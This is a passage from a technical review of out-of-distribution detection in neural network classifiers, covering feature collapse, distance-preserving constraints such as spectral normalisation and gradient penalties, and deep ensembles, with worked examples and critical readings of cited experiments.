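Since the score cannot reveal collapse, researchers look for it in other ways, such as training a network on points in a plane and plotting its certainty across the plane. They often use the two moons dataset, in which the classes are two interlocking crescents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did this with DUQ and found that it was certain only near the crescents when trained with the gradient penalty. Without the penalty, the certain area extended far beyond the data, which means that the network had mapped distant points close to a centroid in feature space.

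A plot can cover the plane, but it can't cover the possible inputs for CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values. Methods that work in the plane may also fail on harder tasks. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints, which bound how far the extractor can shrink or stretch distances, reduced collapse in toy plots but did not significantly improve OOD detection on more complex tasks.

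Plots of the features themselves need even more careful interpretation. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained two small networks on the two moons dataset and projected each network's features onto their two directions of greatest variation. The classes overlapped in the standard network's plot but were separate in the plot for the other network, which had an extra layer for comparing features with learned reference points. Franchi and colleagues present the overlap as feature collapse. But both networks classified about 99% of the points correctly, which an output layer can't do if the two classes have the same features. The standard network must have kept the classes apart in some direction that the projection left out. The plot also contains only the training classes, so it can't show where an unfamiliar point would go.

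For images, the usual test is to collect a set of known OOD inputs and measure the AUROC. Mukhoti and colleagues reason that a collapsed input has the same density as some familiar input, so if the two sets of densities do not overlap, no input in the OOD set has collapsed onto a familiar input in the test. They trained three networks on ordinary and ambiguous digits and used Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. The density score had an AUROC of 0.714 for LeNet (a small early design), 0.890 for VGG-16 (a deeper network without residual connections) and 0.999 for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. For the ResNet, the familiar and OOD densities did not visibly overlap.

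Scores can overlap even when features haven't collapsed. In the worked example, (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) have the same score but different features, so the overlap can come from a score that is too crude. A low AUROC is a reason to suspect collapse, which one can check by trying a different score on the same features.

A model can also have a high AUROC when a minority of inputs collapse. DUQ's AUROC was 0.927, but when van Amersfoort and colleagues plotted its scores, most CIFAR-10 images had a certainty close to 1, while the scores for house numbers were spread evenly over the whole range. Some house numbers therefore scored as high as typical CIFAR-10 images.

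The result also holds only for the OOD set that the researchers chose. The DDU networks that scored 0.979 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN scored 0.913 against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training data. For many uses, no suitable OOD set exists. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give the examples of an unusual traffic situation and an MRI scan that shows a new disease. They therefore chose the strength of DUQ's gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 by how well the score picked out the network's mistakes on familiar images. The chosen setting happened to detect house numbers well too, but a network can be good at spotting its mistakes on familiar images and still map an unfamiliar image to the features of a known class.

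Measures of feature geometry don't require OOD data. One is the ratio of within-class to total variance. Another is the list of singular values, which shows how much the features vary along each independent direction. Values near zero mean that the features occupy only a few directions. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) examined these values for LogitNorm, a training method that rescales the logits to reduce overconfidence, and found almost no variation along several directions.

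Such measures describe only the familiar data, but the same paper also looked at OOD features and found that the features of SVHN images gathered near the origin when a network was trained on CIFAR-10. The paper calls this a collapse too, but here the OOD inputs collapse onto one another, which can make them easier to detect. In the worked example, the origin has a certainty of 0.37, far below the 0.98 of a typical cat.

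### Why test accuracy and likelihood do not show it

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images or by its test likelihood, the probability it gives to their correct labels. Neither measure can show feature collapse, because both depend only on the network's outputs for familiar inputs. In the earlier two-number example, a network that discards x2 makes the same predictions as one that keeps x2 in its features but gives it no weight. The two networks therefore have the same accuracy and likelihood on any test set, although only the second gives (1, 1000) unusual features.

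Experiments with less artificial networks show the same thing. The three networks that Mukhoti and colleagues used to classify digits had similar calibration errors (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 2.2%, 2.1% and 2.3%, but their density AUROCs ranged from 0.714 to 0.999. Choosing a model by accuracy can even select the worse detector. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty lowered DUQ's accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% but raised its AUROC for detecting the house numbers in SVHN.

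A formula in the DDU paper helps explain the gap. For a model of both labels and features,

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z)

A classifier's test likelihood is an average of the first term, while a density score uses the second. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that one set of Gaussians need not be the best choice for both terms, so DDU keeps the softmax layer for class probabilities and uses the Gaussians only for density.

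Measuring log q(z) on the test images would not reveal collapse either. If every feature shrinks to a tenth of its size, the density rises by a factor of ten in each dimension, but familiar and unfamiliar inputs are as easy to separate as before. A network that collapses all inputs onto a small region would have a very high density on the test images.

### Do tight class clusters help?

Distance scores seem to require tightly clustered classes, since a cat image whose features are far from the cat centroid looks like an unfamiliar input. But the training pressure that tightens the classes might also pull unfamiliar inputs toward the centroids. Two sets of experiments appear to give conflicting results on which effect is larger.

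*Don't Collapse Your Features* (May 2026) gives evidence against tight clusters. It compares ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, the penalty that pulls features towards their class centre. Its detector combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures in a small network trained partly on SVHN images. CenterLoss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5 and slightly improved accuracy, but it lowered the average AUROC over three OOD sets from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

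That comparison uses one training run of each version. The paper repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds and got averages from 0.9209 to 0.9448, but it did not repeat the version without CenterLoss. The single run without CenterLoss scored higher than all five, which would happen by chance one time in six if CenterLoss made no difference. The CIFAR-100 results are more convincing because they varied less between runs. The version without CenterLoss scored 0.9079, nearly four standard deviations above the five-run mean of 0.8930 with CenterLoss. CenterLoss probably did some harm there, but a single run without it is weak evidence for a general rule.

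The paper offers two possible explanations, which average AUROCs cannot distinguish. The first is that CenterLoss compresses the space between classes, so OOD inputs there end up closer to a class. Tight clusters alone would have the opposite effect on a Mahalanobis score, because halving the spread of every class quadruples the score of an OOD input that stays where it is. This explanation therefore requires OOD inputs to move towards the classes faster than the classes shrink, which would be feature collapse in the proper sense. The second is that very tight features make the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably. The fault would then be in the score, and the features might still separate the inputs well.

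Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) provide the evidence on the other side in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They changed DDU by dividing each feature vector by its length during training, so that only its direction could distinguish the classes. This made neural collapse happen much sooner. After 60 passes through the training data, their measure of within-class variation relative to between-class variation was 0.17 with the change and 2.69 without.

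Normalising the features also made detection more consistent. It raised the worst-case AUROC for both network sizes, but raised the mean only for the smaller one. Haas and colleagues trained 15 ResNet-18s in each setting on CIFAR-10 and tested them against SVHN. With normalised features and 60 passes over the training data, the mean AUROC was 0.938 and the worst was 0.924. Standard DDU, with 350 passes, had a mean of 0.915 and a worst case of 0.877. With the larger ResNet-50, normalisation raised the worst case from 0.903 to 0.927 but lowered the mean from 0.955 to 0.945.

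These comparisons can't show that neural collapse caused the improvement, since normalisation may help for other reasons. To test this more directly, Haas and colleagues took 15 networks trained for 50 passes without normalisation and continued training them on a loss that rewarded only neural collapse. After two more passes, the AUROC had risen by an average of 0.038, compared with 0.008 for copies that continued with ordinary training. The ordinary copies never gained more than 0.017 on average, even after 20 passes. But after about five passes of training for neural collapse, nearly all the networks became worse than at their peak.

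This result fits the idea that some tightening helps and too much hurts, although Haas and colleagues found no amount of neural collapse that correlated directly with AUROC. In ordinary training, neural collapse and AUROC rose together at first, with a correlation of about 0.89, but the relationship disappeared after 150 passes. The early correlation may only reflect that an untrained network starts low on both.

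Later papers have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that neural collapse harms detection and that normalisation partly corrects this, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments, where normalisation increased neural collapse. Liu and Qin (2025), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, instead build a detector on the geometry that neural collapse produces. It checks whether a feature vector, measured from the overall average, points in the same direction as the predicted class's output weights, and also uses the vector's length. *BootOOD* (2025) objects that many methods of this kind assume a large angle between familiar and unfamiliar features.

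The experiment by Haas and colleagues is the stronger of the two original experiments, with 15 runs per setting and a direct intervention. It also doesn't really contradict the CenterLoss result. CenterLoss applies its pull throughout training, and the networks of Haas and colleagues also got worse when the pressure towards neural collapse went on for too long. Neither experiment tracked how far individual OOD inputs moved relative to the classes, so neither can show when tightening starts to cause feature collapse.

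## The case for constraining the network so that distances survive

Because no score can separate inputs that have the same features, some researchers constrain the network so that inputs that start far apart stay apart in feature space. This approach is attractive because it needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. A constraint that holds for every pair of inputs also covers kinds of input that nobody thought to collect.

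### What the constraint promises

The usual choice is the bi-Lipschitz constraint. It requires two positive numbers, L₁ and L₂, such that for every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where h is the feature extractor and d is a distance between inputs.

The lower bound rules out feature collapse. If L₁ is 0.5, an image at a distance of 10 from every training image must have features at least 5 away from those of every training image. The upper bound stops the features from jumping when the input barely changes. Without it, a little camera noise could move the features of an ordinary cat image far from those of other cat images, and a detector would flag the image.

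The lower bound would also close the gap in Hein and colleagues' theorem, which concerns distances between inputs. As an input moves ever further from the training data, its features would have to move ever further from the training features, so a classifier based on feature distances would also become uncertain.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give a more formal argument for distances. They ask which prediction has the smallest worst-case error when the labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything. For a broad family of error measures, they prove that the answer is

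p(y | x) = p_familiar(y | x) · P(x is familiar) + (1/K) · P(x is unfamiliar)

where K is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier gives an aeroplane a 0.99 probability of being a dog rather than a cat, but there is only a 10% chance that the image is familiar. The best prediction for "dog" is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.55.

To use this rule, a network must estimate whether an input is familiar. Liu and colleagues argue that this requires a good measure of the input's distance from the training data, which in turn requires an output layer that responds to distances between features and a feature extractor that preserves distances between inputs. The theorem itself doesn't involve distance, so this part of the argument depends on how well the chosen distance measures familiarity.

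### The gradient penalty

DUQ encourages the extractor to preserve distances by adding a term to the training loss:

λ · [‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1]²

The gradient ∇ₓ Σ K_c measures how quickly the sum of the kernel values changes with the pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, meaning it is positive whether the gradient is too large or too small.

A one-sided penalty, λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1), applies only to large gradients. It enforces smoothness but still allows the network to give every input the same output. Such a network has a gradient of zero, so its penalty is zero under the one-sided version and λ under the two-sided one. When van Amersfoort and colleagues tried the one-sided version on the two moons dataset, DUQ was still certain in patches well away from the data, much as it was with no penalty.

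But the two-sided penalty doesn't guarantee a lower bound either. Take the function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ from the earlier two-number example. Its gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the penalty is zero, yet g gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at any image the gradient points in only one direction. The penalty doesn't make the output change along the 3,071 directions at right angles to it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument "speculative" and acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

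Judging from its formula, the penalty might help by discouraging the network from mapping a whole class onto one point. A kernel is flat at its peak, so a training image whose features sit exactly on its class centroid has a gradient near zero and incurs nearly the full λ. The penalty could therefore preserve some variation that would otherwise disappear, though it gives no assurance about where the network will place an image of an aeroplane in feature space.

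Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient of the features themselves, which seems more natural. Because the features form a long vector, they had to estimate the penalty from random projections. The results were good on two moons but unsatisfactory on larger datasets. They then tried a reversible feature extractor, which cannot lose information. This also worked on two moons, but they could not get good accuracy from it on images.

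Even the version that works raised the time for one training pass through CIFAR-10 from 27 seconds to 103, and Liu and colleagues found that it could make deep residual networks unstable. Most later methods use spectral normalisation instead.

### Residual blocks and spectral normalisation

A residual network consists mostly of blocks that compute h(x) = x + g(x). The branch g is a small stack of layers, and the connection that carries x past it is what makes a lower bound possible. Suppose the branch has Lipschitz constant a, meaning that it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of a. For two inputs x and x′,

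h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second bracket has length at most a‖x − x′‖. In the worst case it points directly against the first and cancels part of it, and at the other extreme it points the same way. By the triangle inequality,

(1 − a)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − x′‖

If a is below 1, the branch cannot cancel the whole difference between two distinct inputs, so the block cannot map them to the same output. Over L blocks, the lower and upper factors on distance multiply to (1 − a)^L and (1 + a)^L.

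These factors become loose quickly as blocks are added. With a = 0.5 and ten blocks, they are about 0.001 and 58. Suppose the detection score is the distance from an input's features to the nearest training features. A familiar test image at distance d from its nearest training image then scores at most 58d, and an OOD image at distance D scores at least 0.001D. The constraint therefore guarantees that the OOD image scores higher only if D is more than about 59,000 times d. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can't be more than about 55 apart, so the guarantee applies only when the familiar image is almost identical to a training image.

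Lowering a to 0.1 reduces the required ratio from 59,000 to about 7.4, but each block then changes its input very little, which limits what the network can learn.

These methods control a with spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen constant c, scales the weights down to bring the norm to c. For example, if the estimate is 6 and c is 3, the method halves every weight. ReLU units never increase distances, so a branch's Lipschitz constant is at most c with one normalised layer and at most c² with two.

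The lower bound falls to zero when a reaches 1. For example, a branch that computes g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its block collapses every input to x − x = 0. Yet DUE, the deep kernel learning method introduced by van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses c = 3, and values from 3 to 6 are typical. At these settings, the inequality does not rule out feature collapse.

Researchers use such loose settings to preserve accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the smallest constant that did not significantly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues also treat c as a setting to tune, and describe strict preservation of distance as "both impossible and likely undesirable". A very strict bound pushes each block towards copying its input.

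Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network, and in ordinary trained wide residual networks van Amersfoort and colleagues found that some of them stretched distances by a factor of up to about 12. SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies spectral normalisation only to the convolutions, so its batch normalisation layers can still stretch distances beyond the cap. DUE applies it to both, which limits how much the whole network can stretch distances, but with c = 3 there is still no limit on how much it can shrink them.

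### SNGP and DUE

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) both place a Gaussian process on top of a spectrally normalised feature extractor. A full Gaussian process compares an input with every training example, which is too slow for large datasets, so each method uses a different approximation.

SNGP passes the features through a fixed layer of random cosine functions. Inner products between the outputs approximate the kernel, so an ordinary linear layer can produce the logits. After training, SNGP uses a formula to compute the variance of each logit, which grows as the features move away from the training data. It then divides the logit by √(1 + (π/8) · variance). With two classes, a logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when the variance is near zero and 0.79 when the variance is 20.

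DUE summarises the training data with a small set of learned reference points in feature space, called inducing points. Ten are enough for CIFAR-10. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prefer this approximation to SNGP's random cosine layer because that layer has a fixed number of adjustable weights, and enough data removes almost all uncertainty about them. In a one-dimensional regression problem, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between the training points was high with a thousand points but almost zero with a million. DUE's uncertainty was about the same in both cases.

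Liu and colleagues showed why these methods change both the extractor and the output layer. They trained four networks on the two moons dataset. Spectral normalisation alone kept the features well spread, but the ordinary output layer was still confident far from the data. The network with only a Gaussian process output layer was also confident in some regions without training data, because its features had collapsed. Only the network with both changes had low confidence away from the data. This is good evidence that the two changes complement each other on two-dimensional data, where the network does not have to discard dimensions.

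### The problem of downsampling

Image classifiers discard dimensions. DUE turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features, but the derivation of distance preservation for residual blocks assumes that inputs and outputs have the same number of dimensions. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that this assumption is essential, because no function from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz, whatever the constants.

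Their informal argument also gives a way to find collapsed pairs. At any image, a network with fewer features than pixels has directions in which a tiny step leaves the features unchanged, apart from an error proportional to the square of the step. After 1,000 such steps of length 0.001, in directions that don't double back, the image can move a distance of about 1, while the features move by something like 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.001. Covering the same distance in smaller steps makes the change in the features as small as one likes.

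The theorem applies only when the inputs fill a region of the full space. Natural images may occupy a much thinner set, and a network could in principle keep the points of such a set apart in fewer dimensions. Liu and colleagues do define their distance on the set of natural data, but an OOD detector also has to handle inputs outside the set it learned from.

Smith and colleagues offer a different defence, based on how convolutional networks shrink images. A downsampling layer is equivalent to an ordinary full-size layer followed by decimation, which throws away pixels at regular intervals. Decimation affects fine and coarse detail very differently. If one row of an image alternates between white and black and another is solid white, keeping every second pixel can make both solid white. A gradual change from dark on the left to light on the right survives. In the language of signal processing,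 decimation can preserve low frequencies, which are the coarse patterns, and loses only the high ones. (The network must blur the image first, so that the fine patterns don't turn into false coarse ones.)

So the lower bound might still hold for coarse differences. Smith and colleagues prove that a residual block keeps a lower bound on the low-frequency distance between two images if two conditions hold. The residual branch must have a Lipschitz constant below 1, and the difference between the images must have more of its content in the low frequencies than in any other band of the same width. The proof applies the earlier triangle inequality to the blurred images. Extending it to a whole network requires the second condition to hold at every layer.

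They tested this on wide residual networks trained on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The condition on frequencies often failed inside the networks. On Fashion-MNIST it held for 86% of the inputs but for only 18% to 54% of the feature maps they checked. The conclusion held much more often. With a normalisation constant below 1, every branch they checked shrank the low-frequency distance between every pair of images, as the lower bound requires. With a constant of 6, this sometimes failed, and on handwritten digits the first branch shrank the distance for only 55% of pairs.

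The CIFAR-10 results weaken this defence, because every pair passed at every setting, including in networks with no spectral normalisation. The surviving coarse distances may explain why residual networks avoid the worst collapse, but they can't explain a benefit from spectral normalisation if networks without it preserve them too. The test also checks only whether a branch shrinks distances at all, so a branch that shrinks them by 0.1% passes, although it could still cancel almost the whole difference between two inputs. Finally, the pairs came from the familiar datasets, so the test did not compare familiar images with OOD ones.

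Smith and colleagues also searched for collapsed pairs. In CIFAR-10 networks with a constant of 0.9, they could move an image by 4.47 while its features moved by only 0.89. They still found collapsed pairs when they restricted the search to coarse changes. The low-frequency protection became reliable only after they added a blurring filter after every residual block, and these filters reduced accuracy substantially.

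### Does the constraint improve detection?

A method can work well without a guarantee, so the practical case for the constraint rests on experiments that add or remove it. The cleanest positive result comes from DUQ, where adding the gradient penalty to the same network and output layer raised the score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.861 to 0.927. That gain is about twice the standard deviation between the runs without the penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the images within each CIFAR-10 class vary so much that training strongly favors collapsing them onto the centroid.

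The gain depends on the dataset. When the task was to tell Fashion-MNIST images from handwritten digits, a weak penalty (λ = 0.05) raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955. The stronger penalty used for CIFAR-10 (λ = 0.5) lowered it to 0.932.

The DUE paper reports the largest improvement. SV-DKL, an older deep kernel learning method, had an AUROC of 0.498 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. However, the unconstrained version used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained version used a wide residual network with spectral normalisation. The comparison is partly fair, since residual connections are half of the constraint, but it leaves out the obvious control, a wide residual network without spectral normalisation. Collapse in VGG-19 also can't fully explain the 0.498, because GPDNN, another deep kernel method, scored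 0.876 with an unconstrained VGG-19 and 0.958 with the constrained network.

Smith and colleagues ran something close to the missing control, though not with SV-DKL. They trained the same kind of wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with different normalisation constants:

| Normalisation constant | Test accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.935 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.941 | 0.897 |
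| 6 | 95.5% | 0.930 | 0.892 |
| None | 95.5% | 0.956 | 0.902 |

The networks without normalisation had the highest AUROC on both OOD sets. The SVHN scores varied a lot between runs, so the lead there may be due to chance. But on CIFAR-100, the networks with a constant of 0.9 did clearly worse than the unconstrained ones, and 0.9 is the only setting in the table for which the residual-block bound applies. Smith and colleagues report these figures in an appendix as a check that their networks are competitive, but they are some of the most direct evidence about what spectral normalisation adds.

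Other results are kinder to it. The full DDU method scored 0.979 against SVHN, compared with 0.961 for the version without spectral normalisation.

Benkert and colleagues found that the benefit of SNGP can depend on network depth. They trained residual networks of three depths on CIFAR-10, with and without SNGP. With 50 layers, SNGP had an AUROC against SVHN of 0.976, compared with 0.927 for the ordinary network. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.906 with 101 layers and 0.847 with 152, while the ordinary networks stayed at 0.922 and 0.928. SNGP's accuracy also fell, from 95.0% to 90.5%.

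Benkert and colleagues blame the bounds, which loosen exponentially as blocks are added, so that the constraint barely restrains a very deep network. This can't fully explain the results, because if the constraint stopped working, SNGP should behave more like an ordinary network, and the ordinary networks did not lose accuracy with depth. The pattern also did not recur on CIFAR-100, where SNGP was better than the ordinary network at distinguishing the dataset's images from SVHN's at all three depths, with AUROCs of 0.889 to 0.906 compared with 0.851 to 0.859. SNGP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 2.5 to 4 percentage points lower.

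The experiments support using the gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and choosing residual networks over plain ones. The evidence is mixed on whether spectral normalisation adds much to a residual network.

### Does keeping distances oppose learning?

Benkert and colleagues also object to the constraint in principle, because they see training as a search for a minimal sufficient representation. They describe this search using the distances from any chosen input to all the others, measured in input space and in feature space. In their account, training should keep the information that feature distances carry about the labels, while minimizing the information they carry about input distances. A distance constraint works against the second aim by tying feature distances to input distances. They conclude that preserving a distance helps learning only if that distance carries information about the labels,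 and otherwise hinders it.

A supporter of the constraint can accept most of this. The constraint is meant to keep information that the labels don't need, since a network can flag (1, 1000) only if it keeps the irrelevant x₂. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, the effect on accuracy depended on the constant. A constant of 0.9 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with no normalisation, while a constant of 3 did not lower it.

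Benkert and colleagues showed that the loss of accuracy can be larger. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with and without spectral normalisation, after removing some of the training images. The normalised networks were more accurate when images were removed evenly across the classes or from only a few classes, but became significantly less accurate as the imbalance between classes grew. They reason that an unbalanced training set contains more information irrelevant to the task, which the constraint forces the network to keep.

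This test measures classification accuracy, so it can't show that the constraint harms uncertainty estimates. A network might lose accuracy on an unbalanced dataset and still be better at spotting unfamiliar images. The gains in the balanced case also show that the constraint and the learning objective don't always conflict. The result is still a practical warning, because real datasets are often unbalanced, as when a hospital has many more scans of common diseases than of rare ones.

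### Which distance, and how strong a constraint?

The choice of distance is a harder problem for the constraint than compression, because even perfectly preserved pixel distances would not reflect the differences that matter. A slightly shifted copy of a photograph is far from the original in pixel space, so a lower bound based on pixel distance requires the network to keep the two apart. But a cat and a dog in the same pose against the same background may be quite close.

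Liu and colleagues avoid this in their theory by letting d be any suitable distance, such as a measure of how much two sentences differ in meaning. But spectral normalisation limits how much weight matrices stretch Euclidean distance, which for images is the distance between pixel values. The method does not replace it with a more meaningful distance.

Postels and colleagues suspect that this is why a stronger constraint does not reliably give better uncertainty estimates. They trained DUQ, DDU and SNGP on handwritten digits at various constraint strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They measured how well each model's uncertainty separated its correct predictions from its wrong ones, and correlated this with constraint strength. The correlation coefficients were −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP.

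The signs of the coefficients for DDU and SNGP depend on how the table measures "regularization strength". The term suggests that a positive coefficient means a stronger constraint improves results. But for these two methods a smaller setting means a stronger constraint, so if Postels and colleagues used the raw settings, the signs are reversed. The main conclusion holds either way, because one of the two methods improves with a stronger constraint and the other gets worse. DUQ's setting is the weight of the penalty, so a larger number means a stronger constraint on both readings, and its coefficient of −0.83 shows a strong tendency to get worse as the constraint increases.

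But the experiment is a poor test of the theory. The feature extractor had only three hidden layers of 100 units, and a digit image has 784 pixels, so no lower bound on distances could hold for all inputs. Unless the layers had residual connections, spectral normalisation could only limit how much they stretched distances, which if anything makes collapse easier. The main results also concern mistakes on rotated digits rather than the detection of unfamiliar classes, although Postels and colleagues report that the strength of the constraint was not closely related to OOD detection either. The 2023 study of bi-Lipschitz constraints mentioned earlier offers similar evidence.

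One method in the same experiment, MIR, did improve steadily as its regularisation grew stronger, with a correlation of 0.76. MIR does not use distances. It adds a second network that must reconstruct the input from the features, so training directly rewards the extractor for keeping information about the whole image.

### Learned prototypes

Two other methods are designed to avoid collapse without constraining distances. LDU (latent discriminant deterministic uncertainty), from Franchi and colleagues, adds a layer that compares an input's features with a set of learned reference vectors, or prototypes. The output layer then takes the similarities as its input. Training pushes the prototypes apart so that they describe different aspects of the input. DDAR (discriminant distance-awareness representation) builds on the same idea with the stated aim of relaxing the Lipschitz constraint.

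Such a layer can go on top of almost any network, including one without residual connections, and it lets the extractor ignore shifts and other harmless changes. But unlike the constraint, it doesn't guarantee that the extractor preserves distances between inputs. Prototypes can't separate inputs whose features have already merged, so they can help only if training with them leads the extractor to keep information it would otherwise discard. The design doesn't ensure that this information will distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

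## The case for training several members and measuring their disagreement

Distance constraints and learned prototypes are both meant to make a single network keep information that its classification loss does not reward. Ensembling instead allows each network to discard information, but depends on different networks discarding different things. One member may map an image of an aeroplane close to dogs in its feature space while another maps it close to cats. Their predictions then disagree, which signals that the image is unlike the training data.

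### Training a deep ensemble

The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues changes ordinary training very little. Each member minimises a loss based on a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives the best expected score to the true class probabilities. Cross-entropy already qualifies. The members differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, and they never interact, so they can train at the same time on separate machines. (The recipe also has an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs with small alterations that increase the loss.)

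Every member trains on the full dataset. An older method, bagging, gives each model its own random sample of the data, with repeats. A sample of size N drawn from N examples misses a given example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for a large dataset, so each model trains on only about 63% of the examples. Bagging suits models that would otherwise all reach the same solution. The loss of a neural network usually has many local minima, so different starting weights can already lead to different networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

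Different minima are useful only if the networks at those minima behave differently. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) note in *BatchEnsemble* that networks with different random seeds can have similar error rates and still make different mistakes. One theory is that this happens because many images contain several independent clues to their class. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) calls this multi-view data and illustrates it with a thought experiment in which each class has two features, either of which is enough to identify it. Both features appear in 80% of the images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%.

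A network that learns only the first feature can classify 90% of the images. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) summarises the theory that the network then memorises the remaining 10%, which are too few to teach it the second feature. If the random starting weights give each network an equal chance of learning either feature, all five members of an ensemble would learn the same one in only one case out of 16. The 2020 paper supports the theory by showing that ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks detect cars in different ways.

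This should help detect an unfamiliar object that has some of a car's features but not others. But the theory concerns features that predict the label. In the earlier two-number example, x₂ predicts nothing, and because it varies in the training data, the loss penalizes any member whose prediction depends on it. There is no reason to expect that different starting weights will lead some members to keep x₂.

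Random starting weights can help more with inputs that never vary in training. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it receive no gradient from the loss. Each member keeps its own random weights for that pixel, so the members' predictions may differ on an image in which the pixel is bright. Weight decay reduces this diversity by shrinking those weights towards zero in every member. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an ensemble on the two moons dataset without weight decay to encourage diverse solutions. They also suspect that complex datasets leave the members more room to differ while still fitting the data well.

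### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

An ensemble can be unsure for two reasons. Each member may be unsure, or the members may be sure of different things. The standard way to separate these uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. If p_m is the prediction of member m, and p̄ is the average over M members, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member. It measures how much you would learn about the predicted class from knowing which member made the prediction, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

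For example, suppose two members both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5. The averaged prediction and each member's prediction all have an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), so the mutual information is zero. If one member is instead certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog", the averaged prediction is the same, but each member's entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats. The averaged prediction alone therefore doesn't show whether the picture is ambiguous or the members disagree.

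Many experiments measure an ensemble's uncertainty from its averaged prediction rather than from the disagreement among its members. Van Amersfoort and colleagues plotted the entropy of this average in their two moons experiment, and Liu and colleagues used its largest class probability in their image tests. Good results with these scores show that ensembling helps, but not that disagreement is the reason, because averaging also smooths out individual members' errors.

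Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become nearly certain far from the origin, which suggests that disagreement between members matters most there. As each member's own entropy approaches zero, almost all the uncertainty the ensemble expresses has to come from members choosing different classes.

### A two-member example

Suppose the inputs are points on a plane, with one class at (−1, −1) and the other at (1, 1). Each member computes a single logit and assigns the class at (1, 1) a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

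In the split pair, one member's logit is 4x₁ and the other's is 4x₂. In the matching pair, both members' logits are 2(x₁ + x₂). All four members have a logit of 4 at (1, 1) and −4 at (−1, −1), so they fit the training data equally well. The table gives each pair's probabilities and its mutual information in nats.

| Input | Split pair | Mutual information | Matching pair | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
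| (1, 1) | 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| (6, −2) | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.69 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 |
| (4, −2) | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 |

At (6, −2), the split pair disagrees about as strongly as two members can, while the matching pair agrees with near certainty. The point (1, −1) gives the best argument for ensembling. Suppose the split pair's features are x₁ and x₂. One member then maps this point to 1, the same value as the class at (1, 1), and the other maps it to −1, the same value as the class at (−1, −1). Feature collapse is complete in both members, so a distance score on either one would rate the input as perfectly typical. Their disagreement still detects the input, because the two members place it in different classes.

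Both members of the matching pair compute x₁ + x₂, which equals 2 at both (4, −2) and (1, 1), so neither a distance score nor disagreement can distinguish the two inputs. Adding a hundred more members with the same logit would not help.

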